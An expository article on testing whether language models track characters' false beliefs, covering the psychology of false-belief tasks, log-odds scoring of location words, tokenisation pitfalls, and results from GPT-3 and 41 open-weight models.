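# Testing whether language models represent other agents' beliefs

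## False-belief stories and what they are meant to show

In a false-belief story, a character misses a change and so goes on believing something that is no longer true. Developmental psychologists have used these short stories since the early 1980s to find out when children grasp that another person's belief can differ from reality. In recent years researchers have given similar stories to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They want to find out whether a model keeps what a character believes separate from what is true in the story. Psychologists call the broader ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and other mental states "theory of mind" or "mentalizing".

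Testing a program that learns only from text is one way to find out how much of this ability language alone can supply. How researchers interpret such tests could also affect decisions about deception and persuasion by language models, as Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) point out in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*. Well before anyone tried these stories on a machine, psychologists argued over whether they measure theory of mind at all.

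### One story, three questions

Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, compared human readers with GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, on stories about a moved object. In one story, Sean finishes reading, puts his book in a box and takes a sweater out of a basket. Anna comes in. Sean goes to the kitchen for food, and while he is gone, Anna moves the book from the box to the basket. Sean returns and wants to continue reading.

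In the false-belief version, Sean puts the book in the box (the Start location), and Anna moves it to the basket (the End location) while he is out of the room, so he should believe that it is still in the box. In the true-belief version, he watches Anna move the book before he goes to the kitchen, and he comes back correctly believing that it is in the basket.

A reader can face three questions about either version, and each works equally well as an unfinished sentence for a language model to complete.

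| Question | Unfinished sentence | False-belief story | True-belief story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief question | Sean thinks the book is in the … | box (Start) | basket (End) |
| Fact question | At the end of the story, the book was in the … | basket (End) | basket (End) |
| Memory question | At the start of the story, Sean put the book in the … | box (Start) | box (Start) |

The method relies on the fact that only the answer to the belief question depends on what Sean saw. A reader who always names the book's real location gets the belief question right in the true-belief story and wrong in the false-belief story, and a reader who always names the first location does the reverse, so neither habit works for both stories. The belief question can also be about action. "Sean goes to get the book from the …" has the same right answers, but the reader has to infer the belief that guides him.

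The fact and memory questions are checks. Rivière and colleagues gave their models sentences much like those in the table, reasoning that tracking where things are is probably a precondition for tracking where somebody believes they are. They also note that a true-belief story does not strictly require mentalizing, because the character and the reader have the same information. The sweater is included so that the story mentions the box and the basket twice each, which means that counting mentions does not help in finding the answer.

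### Why the belief has to be false

The false-belief design goes back to David Premack and Guy Woodruff's 1978 article "Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?" Several philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, replied that predicting what another individual will do is weak evidence of understanding its mind. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, explain why with an example. Suppose some chocolate is in a basket, and one animal expects another, which is looking for food, to search there. The first animal may have worked out what the second believes, but it may equally well expect a search in the basket simply because the chocolate is there. When a belief is true, belief and reality lead to the same prediction, so the prediction can't show which of them the animal relied on. When the belief is false, they lead to different predictions, and the correct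 one is that the other animal will search where it wrongly believes the chocolate to be.

The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned this argument into an experiment in 1983. Children between three and nine watched two sketches. In the best-known one, a boy named Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play, and his mother then moves it to another cupboard. The children had to show where Maxi would look when he returned. According to the study's abstract, which PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page reprints, none of the 3–4-year-olds pointed to the correct place in both sketches, against 57% of the 4–6-year-olds and 86% of the 6–9-year-olds. Forgetting explains few of the failures, since 4–6-year-olds who went wrong had lost track of the original location in only about 20% of cases. Children who answered correctly also predicted, in 85% of cases, that the character would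 tell a friend the original location and would try to mislead an opponent by naming the place where the object really was.

Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, adapted the procedure to study autistic children. Their simpler version, in which Anne moves something that Sally has left in her basket, became the standard one. In another variant, the unexpected-contents task, an experimenter shows a child a familiar sweet packet, lets the child guess that it holds sweets, and then reveals a pencil inside. In the form described by Hedger and Fabricius (2011) in *True Belief Belies False Belief*, the experimenter then asks what a friend who sees only the closed packet will think it contains.

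### What passes and failures leave open

Bloom and German wanted their colleagues to stop using the task as a test of theory of mind, and they had two separate complaints.

One problem with the false-belief task is that passing it takes more than an understanding of minds. The child has to follow two characters, realise that Sally could not have seen the move, remember both locations, and understand that the question is about where Sally *will* look, not where she *should* look. Some experiments remove the false belief but keep similar difficulties. In the false-photograph task, somebody photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the child has to report what the picture shows. Three-year-olds fail this too, though nobody in it believes anything false. Roth and Leslie's "screens task" doesn't even involve a picture. A marble sits in a box behind a screen, an experimenter moves a second marble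 from a replica box to a replica basket in front of the screen, and the child has to report where the hidden marble is. Three-year-olds also fail this task, so we can infer rather little about what a child lacks from a wrong answer about Sally.

The other complaint is that a child can understand a good deal about minds and still fail the standard task. Bloom and German cite an experiment with two-year-olds who needed help to get a toy down from a high shelf. The children were more likely to name the toy and gesture towards it if their parent had been absent when it was put there. They seem to have been adjusting to what the parent knew, at an age when no child passes the standard task.

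They still saw some use in the task. A failure may be uninformative, but they thought success by a two-year-old or a chimpanzee would be big news. It is harder to treat a language model's success that way, because a model trained on a large share of the internet, unlike a chimpanzee, has very probably read retellings of the Sally–Anne story. Trott, Jones and colleagues wrote new stories for this reason. The complaint about failure applies to models almost unchanged, since a model can miss the belief question because it has lost track of the book. The fact and memory questions help to show when that has happened.

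Hedger and Fabricius also question whether children who pass false-belief tasks are reasoning about beliefs. A child might reason that Maxi cannot see the chocolate, so he does not know where it is, so he will get it wrong. With only two cupboards, "getting it wrong" means choosing the empty one, which is the correct answer. The child can therefore pass by attributing ignorance to Maxi, without attributing a false belief. The same rule gives a wrong answer if Maxi watches the move, leaves and comes back, because he still cannot see into the cupboards. In three studies with 108 children, Fabricius and co-workers found, as this account predicts, that many four- and five-year-olds who would pass a false-belief task failed the true-belief version. By their classification, only 44% of children aged five and a half actually reasoned about beliefs. Perner and Horn published results that they took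 to refute the account, and Fabricius, one of its originators, is reviewing his own work here. Whoever is right about children, a false-belief story with two possible answers is easy to pass for the wrong reason when it is used on its own. The true-belief story about Sean can expose this rule, because Sean watches Anna before he goes to the kitchen.

### How a language model arrives at a word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts these scores into the probability that each token comes next. After "Sean thinks the book is in the", a model might give "box" 40% and "basket" 25%, and divide the rest among "kitchen", "same" and other tokens. To write a reply, the program selects one token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. Researchers who use false-belief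 stories often compare the probabilities of the two location words, usually as log-odds, instead of having the model write a reply.

The probabilities come from training, in which the program predicts the next token in existing text, compares its prediction with the actual token, and adjusts its weights. These weights are the billions of numbers that determine its calculations, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. GPT-3 has no built-in notion of persons or beliefs, as Trott and colleagues stress, so its responses to Sean's story come from patterns in text.

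Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes anew for each text. A model is a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of these numbers for every token, and the next layer revises the lists. A mechanism called attention lets the list for one token take in information from the lists for earlier tokens. The activations at the last word of "Sean thinks the book is in the" can therefore contain information about Sean's trip to the kitchen. Any record the model keeps of where Sean believes the book is while it processes the story must be somewhere in the activations it computes.

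Models also differ in what their makers do after the first round of training. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, sort them by intended use:

- A base model has learned only to continue text.
- An instruction-tuned model has had further training on requests with suitable replies, and often also on pairs of replies in which one is marked as the better.
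- A reasoning model has had training that encourages it to write out intermediate steps before an answer, frequently with rewards for answers that a program can check.

The labels cover quite different training methods. For instance, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 models were trained on both example replies and preference pairs, while K2-V2 was trained only on example replies.

An unfinished sentence is a natural test format for a base model, but not for an instruction-tuned or reasoning model. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave unfinished sentences to both base and instruction-tuned models, and ran a further analysis in which the instruction-tuned models had to answer a question. A reasoning model normally starts its written reasoning with the first token after a question, so comparing the probabilities of "box" and "basket" at that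 point leaves out the reasoning it was trained to do.

### Three claims, and the evidence each one needs

People who say that a language model "tracks" Sean's belief may have any of three claims in mind, and each asks for more than the one above it:

1. *Sensitivity:* the model's answers vary with what the character saw.
2. *Representation:* the model's activations carry the character's belief.
3. *Use:* the model draws on that information to produce its answer.

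Stories are enough to show that a model is sensitive to what a character has witnessed. Trott and colleagues, who tested 41 models, count a model as sensitive if the relative probability of the Start word and the End word shifts systematically with what the character witnessed, after controlling for the wording of the last sentence and the order in which the locations appear. This is a modest standard, because a model can meet it and still fail every false-belief question. For example, it might give "basket" the higher probability in both versions of Sean's story, but by a smaller margin when Sean has missed the move.

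Sensitivity does not settle whether a model represents beliefs. Researchers who study animals have faced this difficulty for decades, as Trott and colleagues note in the GPT-3 paper. Almost any behaviour that suggests an animal reads minds could also come from learned regularities in what others visibly do. In Sean's case, the regularity might be that people go back to where they last saw a thing. A model could apply it without anything that deserves to be called a belief, though it is unclear how far a dependable record of where Sean last saw the book differs from a record of what he believes. One remedy from the animal literature is to vary what prevents a character from seeing. If the answers treat a barrier, closed eyes and a turned head alike, an explanation based on one familiar phrase becomes less plausible. Such results make representation more likely, but they remain indirect evidence.

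Activations provide more direct evidence. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input, to distinguish stories in which Sean believes the book is in the box from stories in which he believes it is in the basket. If the probe also succeeds on stories it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information that correlates with his belief. Researchers still need to check what that information is, because the probe may be detecting words such as "while he is away", which appear in a false-belief story but may be missing from its true-belief partner. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information, which can be present in the activations without affecting the answer.

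To test whether a model uses the information in its activations, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes as predicted. Kouwenhoven and colleagues did this with a version of OLMo 2, a model whose weights and training data are public. They computed the average difference in activations between stories that end with "thinks" and the same stories ending with an action such as "goes to get", then added or subtracted that difference while the model processed other stories. An intervention tests only the contrast used to create it, which here was the wording of the last sentence. Testing whether a model uses Sean's belief would require stories that differ in what Sean saw. Probes and interventions both require access to a model's activations, which companies that offer their models only as an online service do not usually give to outsiders.

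Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, make a different distinction, between matching human behaviour and matching the computation behind it. They describe theory of mind as a mapping from an observed action to a mental state. One can ask whether a model infers the same mental state as a person does, or whether it uses the same mapping to do so. For example, a program that looks up products in a stored table gives the same answers as a person who multiplies. If a pair of numbers is missing from the table, the program's makers can add it, which raises the program's score without changing its method. Hu and colleagues also discuss the mirror test, which an animal with a red dot on its forehead passes if it touches the dot on its own body after seeing its reflection. An engineer who has heard of the test could program a robot to raise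 its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot appears, and the robot would pass without giving any evidence that it recognizes itself.

Hu and colleagues use the distinction to explain why published verdicts on language models conflict. Most favourable studies report that models give the same answers as people, while most unfavourable ones alter the stories, find that models fail, and conclude that models don't use the human method. Both can be right. Hu and colleagues think evaluation should concentrate on computation, but this is hard because psychologists disagree about what *f* is in people. People may reason backwards from behaviour using a theory of how minds cause it, simulate their own decisions, or infer a mental state fairly directly from visible features.

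Sensitivity concerns behaviour, while representation and use concern computation, which need not work as it does in humans. A model could hold a record of Sean's belief and rely on it for every answer, but have built that record in a way that no person does. Probes and interventions could show that the model has and uses such a record without answering Hu and colleagues' question about *f*.

Trott and colleagues describe two views that would make all this work irrelevant. On the "duck test" view, behaviour that we accept as evidence of belief attribution in infants and apes should also count as evidence in machines. On the "axiomatic rejection" view, a system without a body or a social life cannot attribute beliefs however it answers, so a pass only discredits the test. Trott and colleagues endorse neither view, and treat whether people and language models solve the task with similar representations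 as an empirical question.

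## How two token logits become an answer

A researcher needs only two of the model's logits, from a single pass through the story, to find out whether the model links Sean's belief to the box or to the basket.

### From logits to log-odds

Trott and colleagues used 192 short passages, each a story followed by an unfinished sentence such as "Sean thinks the book is in the". A program splits the passage into tokens and feeds them to the model. The researchers then take the model's log probability for the Start word ("box") as the next word and subtract its log probability for the End word ("basket"). The result is the log-odds, which is positive when "box" is more probable than "basket".

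The subtraction is simpler than it looks. To turn logits into probabilities, a model uses the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of these powers over the whole vocabulary. With *z* for a logit and *Z* for that sum, the log probabilities are:

log p(Start) = z(Start) − log Z

log p(End) = z(End) − log Z

Both words are candidates for the same position after the same text, so *Z* is the same in both lines and drops out when one is subtracted from the other:

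log-odds = z(Start) − z(End)

The difference between two raw logits is therefore all that the readout needs, provided that each word is a single token. To express it as a percentage, researchers can ask how the model would divide its probability if these two words were the only ones available. The logistic function gives the answer:

p(Start) / (p(Start) + p(End)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

Log-odds of 0 mean an even split, and log-odds of 3 mean about 95% for Start. A forced-choice readout keeps only the sign of the log-odds. Kouwenhoven and colleagues, for example, count the location word with the higher probability as the model's answer. This sets the threshold at zero, but researchers can choose a different one.

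### The probability that goes to other words

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "box" a probability of 0.06 and "basket" 0.02, and spreads the other 0.92 over the rest of its vocabulary. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of 0.06/0.02, which is 1.10, and the two-way share of "box" is 0.06/0.08, or 75%. That sounds like a fairly confident answer, but the model mostly expected some other word. Quite different models would get the same score, as these invented cases show:

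| p(Start) | p(End) | All other words | Log-odds | Two-way share of Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 75% |
| 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 1.10 | 75% |
| 0.0006 | 0.0002 | 0.9992 | 1.10 | 75% |

Researchers who publish log-odds should therefore also report the total probability on the two candidates, which is 80% in the first row and 0.08% in the last. The total is easy to compute, and without it a reader can't tell whether the model put most of its probability on the two locations or almost none.

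Which other words make up the 0.92 also matters, but the log-odds don't show this. If most of it is on "kitchen", the model may have failed to track the story. If most of it is on "same", the model may be about to write "the same place he left it", which is the Start answer in different words.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the second problem in *Surface Form Competition*. Several wordings of the same answer split a limited amount of probability, and usually only one of them is on the researcher's list. In one example, the question is what a man should use to submerge himself in water. A language model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which is not listed, so a silly option such as "puddle" may score higher than "whirlpool bath", the only sensible option on the list. In another, GPT-3 correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America,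 but ranks "Canada" first if the correct option is written "U.S. of A."

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that unlisted wordings cannot reverse a choice if their total probability is smaller than the gap between the top two options. In the first row of the table, the other words have 0.20 and the gap is 0.40, so they cannot change the answer from "box". In the second row, the gap is only 0.04, so "basket" would be ahead if a twentieth of the remaining probability were on other ways of saying it. This is another reason to report the total.

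Holtzman and colleagues proposed dividing each option's probability by the probability it has after a short neutral text, so that a rare wording is not penalised for being rare. For the sentence "The bar closed because", the neutral text is "because". On the log scale, this division becomes subtraction of a baseline, so it is also a form of bias correction. With the largest GPT-3, the correction raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on ARC-Easy, another set of such questions.

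False-belief stories are probably less exposed to the problem than quizzes, because the story itself supplies the words "box" and "basket" and a model tends to reuse them. Still, a model that would pick the right answer from a list can miss it when free to choose its words. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) studied language models trained to describe another model's activations, and asked them to name a secret word that the other model had learned to hide. On all four models tested, scoring 20 candidate words gave more correct answers than free text did, in one case more than twice as many. Torrielli and colleagues explain this by surface-form competition, in which generic words like "secret" take probability from the right word in free text. Forced choice also benefits from always returning a word from the list, whereas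 a free answer without one counts as wrong. Random guessing is right 5% of the time with 20 words but half the time with just a box and a basket, so luck alone can make a forced choice look much better than a written answer.

### Words of more than one token

A tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, may keep "box" whole and split "cupboard" into "cup" and "board". For such split words, Trott and colleagues add the log probabilities of the pieces, which is the same as multiplying the probabilities. If "cup" has a probability of 0.05 and "board" has a probability of 0.90 after "cup", then "cupboard" has a probability of 0.045. (These numbers are invented too.) Raw logits are not enough to compare "cupboard" with "box", because the model predicts "board" from a different preceding text, and the softmax sum for that extra step does not cancel.

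Some researchers divide the summed log probability by the number of tokens. This length normalisation is meant to help long answers, which lose probability with every further token, and Holtzman and colleagues describe it as standard practice at the time. It can distort comparisons between single words. Suppose "box" is one token with a probability of 0.10, and so a log probability of −2.30, while "cupboard" is two tokens with a summed log probability of −3.10. "Box" has the higher sum, but "cupboard" has the higher average per token, at −1.55. The average favours "cupboard" because its second token was nearly certain after the first, which has nothing to do with what anybody in the story believes.

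An experiment with longer answers shows that the choice of scoring method can produce a finding. In *From Retrieval to Weights*, Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026) trained a separate copy of a small model on the web pages each person had visited, then tested whether it chose that person's answers in a 36-question quiz. With length-normalised scores, agreement rose by 5 percentage points, but the gain vanished when the researchers also subtracted a baseline for each option. They conclude that training had shifted the models toward generic answer texts rather than toward the individual.

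A less visible error concerns where a word ends. In the tokenisers of GPT models and many others, a token that starts a word includes the space before it, and nothing marks the end. The probability of the token "mark" after "She saw the" therefore includes cases in which the text goes on to "marker". Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, derived the correction:

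p(word) = p(its tokens) × p(a new word starts after it) / p(a new word starts before it)

The end of the text counts as a new word. In a comparison of two locations, the denominator is the same for both and cancels, as *Z* did, so the correction depends only on how likely each word is to be complete. If a model assigns a probability of 0.30 to "bed" continuing with a piece such as "room" or "side", the corrected probability of "bed" is 70% of the uncorrected one, and its log-odds fall by 0.36. If neither word is likely to continue, the correction has little effect.

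Researchers also have to decide what counts as a new word. Sean's sentence normally ends with the location, so the most likely token after "box" is a full stop, which has no leading space. A researcher who counts only tokens with a leading space as new words would treat "box." as an unfinished word. Pimentel and Meister describe this choice, which depends on how the researcher defines a word.

They found the uncorrected calculation in many recent studies of language. When they repeated two kinds of analysis with the correction, one on reading times and one on word lengths, the measured values changed by a statistically significant amount, but the original conclusions held. Kouwenhoven and colleagues apply the correction to the 192 passages that Trott and colleagues score with plain sums, so the two teams' log-odds for the same passage and model may differ slightly.

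### Letters, questions and chat formats

Researchers can avoid problems with synonyms and words split into several tokens by labelling the locations, say "A. box" and "B. basket", and comparing the probabilities of the two letters. However, models assign some letters higher probability than others regardless of which location they label.

Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, gave models a text in which a person chooses at random between equally likely lettered options, and cut it off just before the choice. The models should have given every option the same probability, but they favoured the first. Wigbels and colleagues, summarising earlier experiments, report that the preference depends more on the letter than on the option's place in the list. An example in the prompt can also make a model favour a letter. When Wang, Ma and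 colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, showed models a sample question that ended with "Answer: C", the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 gave C the highest probability about 85% of the time. When the prompt only told it to start with a letter, it did so 32% of the time.

If the box, the false-belief answer, is always option A, a model that favours "A" will seem to attribute false beliefs. Presenting every story twice, with the letters swapped, exposes this bias. Swapping does not help if a model cannot use the lettered format at all. The retrained models of Wigbels and colleagues had learned to continue web pages but had no training in following instructions. On a control set of four-option questions, they performed at chance when scored by letter but reached 70–72% when scored by the text of the options, so a researcher who used only letters would have concluded that they could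 not answer the questions.

Researchers can also choose whether to give the model an unfinished sentence or a question. Instruction-tuned models have learned to reply inside a chat template, a fixed layout with markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Trott and colleagues therefore put the story and the question "Where does David think the wine is?" in the user's message and began the model's reply with "David thinks the wine is in the". They then compared the two location words as before. With this opening, the model cannot begin with a greeting or a refusal, and the location should come next.

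The change made little difference. The 21 instruction-tuned models averaged 62% correct with the question and 59.4% with the plain unfinished sentence, and the best models did not improve.

Mondal and colleagues found a much larger gap between the two formats in 12 models, but on a different kind of task. For example, they asked a multiple-choice question about the probability that a fair die lands on a given face, and compared the answer with the model's continuation of "The die lands on face". Models that correctly chose 1/6 often put far too much probability on face 1 in the continuation. Here the formats arguably test two abilities, knowing that a die is fair and spreading predictions evenly over six numbers. With David's wine, the answer is the same location in both formats, which may be why Trott and colleagues saw a difference of only about three points.

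### When the first token and the written answer disagree

The readout predicts what a model would write only if the next token is the answer. Wang and colleagues checked this for six instruction-tuned models from 2023 and early 2024. They asked 414 opinion-survey questions, each with its lettered options in ten orders, and recorded the option letter with the highest probability at the first token of the reply. Then they let the model write its reply and used a separate trained classifier to determine which option it had chosen. The two options differed in 66.2% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and in 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version.

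Many of the mismatches were refusals. Others arose because a chat model often opens with a word such as "Sure". At that point the option letters have little probability, and the order among them may have nothing to do with the answer that follows. Disagreement was also common on MMLU, a large exam-style test, where refusals should matter less:

| Model | First token and text disagree | Accuracy from text | Accuracy from first token |
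|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

The first-token readout thus underrated the models, especially those whose written answers it predicted worst. It can also overrate a model. The smallest Llama 2 refused every MMLU question about moral scenarios, so its written answers there scored zero, but its first-token probabilities still yielded choices. *Look at the Text* (2024) also reports that written answers change less than first-token answers when the questions are altered, except in one model where the two readouts mostly agreed anyway.

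These were fairly small models by current standards, and lettered survey questions are close to a worst case. Few models will refuse to say where a book is, and a reply that already begins "Sean thinks the book is in the" can't open with "Sure". The figures should therefore not be applied directly to false-belief stories. But they show that a forced choice measures a model's probabilities at one point in a text, and that testing a claim about what the model would tell a user also requires written replies.

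*Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua, 2026) gives a reason for caution about treating a model's written reply as its real answer and the probabilities as an approximation to it. The researchers work at a company, Amity, and their models predict whether a shopper will, for example, redeem a coupon. In the scored version, they divide the probability of "YES" by the combined probability of "YES" and "NO" at the first token, the same two-way share as for the box and the basket. In the generated version, the model first writes two to four sentences of reasoning, and the researchers then read the same share. They judged both versions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen shopper who acted has a higher score than one who did not.

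The scored version did better in 12 of 13 comparisons, by 1.5 to 14.5 points. The exception was a model not trained for the task, which did 2.2 points better after writing its reasons but did worse after writing them on two other sets of shoppers. The gap tended to be widest in models trained on written rationales. Kraisingkorn and colleagues suggest that a rationale of a few sentences leaves out evidence that was in the prompt. Where the gap was large, the rationales often no longer mentioned the most predictive fact about the shopper and used stock phrases instead.

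Kraisingkorn and colleagues compared both readouts with what shoppers had really done, and the written one was not automatically more accurate. Their study does not settle which readout is better for false-belief stories, because predicting a purchase from dozens of weak clues is a different task from working out what Sean saw, where a written step such as "Sean was in the kitchen" could well help. Belief questions also have correct answers, so researchers can score both readouts on the same stories.

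### Which models the readout suits

The readout works on base models, as Mondal and colleagues stress, because completing a sentence takes no training in dialogue. It also gives the exact ratio of the two tokens' probabilities in a single pass. In the invented example with probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02, a researcher who sampled replies instead would see "box" about six times in a hundred and "basket" about twice, and would need many replies to estimate the ratio accurately.

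The score is also graded. Suppose the log-odds are −0.5 when Sean misses the move and −2.0 when he watches it. A forced choice gives "basket" both times, so it records one wrong answer and one right one. The log-odds also show that Sean's absence raised the score by 1.5, towards "box". Trott and colleagues test for this shift.

Closed models mostly cannot be tested this way. Kraisingkorn and colleagues could not obtain the scored readout for OpenAI's gpt-5.5 because the company's interface returned no token probabilities, so they asked the model to state a number instead, once before its reasoning and once after. Trott and colleagues leave out closed models because a model's training text and size are rarely disclosed, and because companies withdraw old versions. The GPT-3 model from the team's earlier study is no longer available, so nobody can repeat that measurement.

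Reasoning models are harder to score this way. Kouwenhoven and colleagues score the location words right after the story in these models too, so their results show what the models do without written reasoning. One could instead let the model finish reasoning, add "Sean thinks the book is in the", and compare the two words there, much as Kraisingkorn and colleagues did with "YES" and "NO". The log-odds then depend on the particular chain of reasoning, so a fair estimate has to average the probabilities over many chains, which requires sampling again. If the reasoning already contains "Sean still thinks it is in the box", the probability of "box" will be close to 1 however uncertain the earlier reasoning was, so the score mostly measures whether the model can repeat its own conclusion.

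## Experiments that score stories by log-odds

Four studies have applied the log-odds readout to the same 192 short passages. Trott and colleagues wrote the passages to compare GPT-3 with human readers, and later ran them on 41 newer models. Kouwenhoven and colleagues and Rivière and colleagues used them to test how the wording of the last sentence and the amount of training affect a model's answers. Because the stories are the same, differences between the results must come from the models, how far through training they were tested, or the scoring. But a flaw in the stories would affect all four studies.

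### Twelve scenarios in sixteen versions

In one of the 12 scenarios, Ed comes home, puts his keys in the hall (Start) and leaves his bag in the study (End). Seana later moves the keys to the study. Trott and colleagues varied four features of each scenario, with two options per feature, and used every combination, which gives 16 versions of each scenario and 192 passages in all.

| What varies | One option | The other option |
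|---|---|---|
| What Ed sees | He watches Seana move the keys, then goes to the bathroom | He goes to the bathroom and doesn't see Seana move the keys |
| Closing sentence | "Ed thinks the keys are in the" | "Ed goes to get the keys from the" |
| Location mentioned first | He puts down his keys, then his bag (hall first) | He puts down his bag, then his keys (study first) |
| Location mentioned last | Seana moves the keys from the hall to the study | Seana moves the keys to the study from the hall |

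Some closing sentences about action have the character look for the object instead, as in "looks for the book in the".

With this design, a model can't do better than 50% unless it responds to some difference between the stories in which the character watches the move and those in which he misses it. Each passage has a twin with the same closing sentence and the same order of locations, but the twins differ in whether the character saw the move, so they have opposite right answers. A rule that ignores what the character saw gives the same answer to both, so it gets one right and one wrong. Examples of such rules are "name the place mentioned first", "name the place mentioned last", and "pick Start after 'thinks' and End after 'goes to get'".

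Researchers need to balance the order of the locations because language models sometimes favour words from the beginning or end of a text. The most natural telling mentions the keys' first location first, so a model that favours early words would score well on false-belief stories and poorly on true-belief ones. Balancing the order also lets researchers measure this preference. Comparing the two closing sentences shows whether a model needs the word "thinks" to take the character's view into account. Ed also leaves the room in both kinds of story, before the move in false-belief stories and after it in true-belief ones, so a model can't get both right by naming the old place whenever he leaves.

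Balancing can't remove the words that describe what the character saw. "Watches" appears in the true-belief stories, and phrases such as "while he is away" appear in the false-belief ones. A model that had only learned to connect "watches" with the new location could get a perfect score. All 12 scenarios also share one plot, and Trott and colleagues acknowledge that more varied stories would reduce the chance that a model succeeds through a shortcut specific to this plot.

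The team wrote new passages, so GPT-3 could not have memorized the answers. This is less certain for later models, because the passages have been public for some time. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the published training data of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two families of models from the Allen Institute for AI, and did not find the passages. A large collection of web pages had seven matches for addresses where the dataset is stored, but the saved text of those pages did not contain the stories. The search can't rule out that the models learned from the many retellings of the Sally–Anne story, which has the same plot.

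### GPT-3 and 613 people

In the original study, Trott and colleagues tested text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 with about 175 billion parameters (weights) and extra training in following instructions. They published their analysis plan before collecting the data.

To test for sensitivity, the researchers fitted a regression that predicted each passage's log-odds from the four features in the table. They let the average log-odds and the effect of what the character saw vary by scenario, so that one unusual scenario could not produce the result. When they left out what the character saw, the fit worsened by far more than chance would explain (χ² = 18.6, p < 0.001). The log-odds were lower when the character had watched the move, which means GPT-3 shifted towards End when it should have.

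When scored as a forced choice between Start and End, GPT-3's answers were right on 74.5% of the passages. Mentioning Start first raised the log-odds by 1.32, which makes the ratio of Start's probability to End's nearly four times as high. Which location the passage mentioned last made no significant difference. If all the stories had used the natural order, which mentions Start first, GPT-3 would therefore have looked better on false-belief stories than it was.

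The researchers also checked whether the two-word comparison had overstated the model's accuracy. They took the most probable next word in the whole vocabulary and counted anything other than the right location as wrong. Accuracy was 73.4%, a difference of about two passages, so when this model preferred the right location in these stories, that location was nearly always its most probable next word. By this measure, the largest GPT-3 without the later tuning was right on 60.4% of the passages, and the smallest models did no better than chance.

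For the human comparison, 1,156 people recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, each read one passage. On a new page, they completed the closing sentence with one word and then answered two check questions about where the object was at the start and end of the story. The researchers excluded 513 people for getting at least one check question wrong, 17 for completing the sentence with a word that named neither location, and 13 for not being native English speakers. Of the remaining 613, 82.7% completed the sentence correctly.

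People therefore outperformed GPT-3 by about eight percentage points, but this result depends on excluding participants who failed the check questions. When they are included, accuracy among everyone who named one of the two locations was 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's. Trott and colleagues have good reason to prefer the higher figure. Three-quarters of the wrong answers to the check questions named neither location, which suggests that many participants had not read the story or were automated programs. But the checks also remove people who read the story and forgot where the object was, and these people would have found the belief question harder too. GPT-3 answered both check questions correctly on 86% of the passages, so the same rule would have removed far less of its data.

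The 82.7% figure therefore describes readers who had just shown that they remembered both locations. The 41-model study and Kouwenhoven and colleagues use the same human data, so the figure matters beyond GPT-3.

### Forty-one open-weight models

Trott and colleagues repeated the analysis on 41 open-weight models to test whether the result from one model was typical. The models, whose weights anyone can download, came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families.

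If none of the 41 models responded to what the character saw, about two would still appear to do so at the usual 5% threshold. The researchers corrected for this with the Holm–Bonferroni method, which tests the strongest result against a threshold of 5% divided by 41, the next strongest against 5% divided by 40, and so on until a result fails. Fourteen models (34%) passed, and all of them shifted in the right direction, towards End when the character had watched the move.

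The test may have missed some sensitivity in the other 27 models, because it used only 12 scenarios and a strict corrected threshold. When the researchers analysed all 41 models together, the log-odds were on average 1.5 lower in true-belief stories, although a few strongly sensitive models could account for much of that difference.

The models' average accuracy was 56.4%, not far above the 50% that a rule ignoring the character would achieve. The best models, 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, reached 74.5%, the same as GPT-3 and about eight points below people.

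Larger models generally did better. The researchers predicted each model's accuracy from its size, the amount of text it was trained on, and whether it had instruction tuning. Together these factors explained 44% of the variation between models, but only size had a significant effect of its own, with accuracy rising about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. The relationship was loose; for example, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored higher than the 32-billion-parameter version.

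In a supplementary test, the team ran seven larger models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. All seven were sensitive, but their accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 73.4%, and none was more accurate than the best smaller model. An instruction-tuned version of Mixtral had the lowest accuracy. Its log-odds shifted reliably with what the character saw, but it often gave the wrong location the higher probability.

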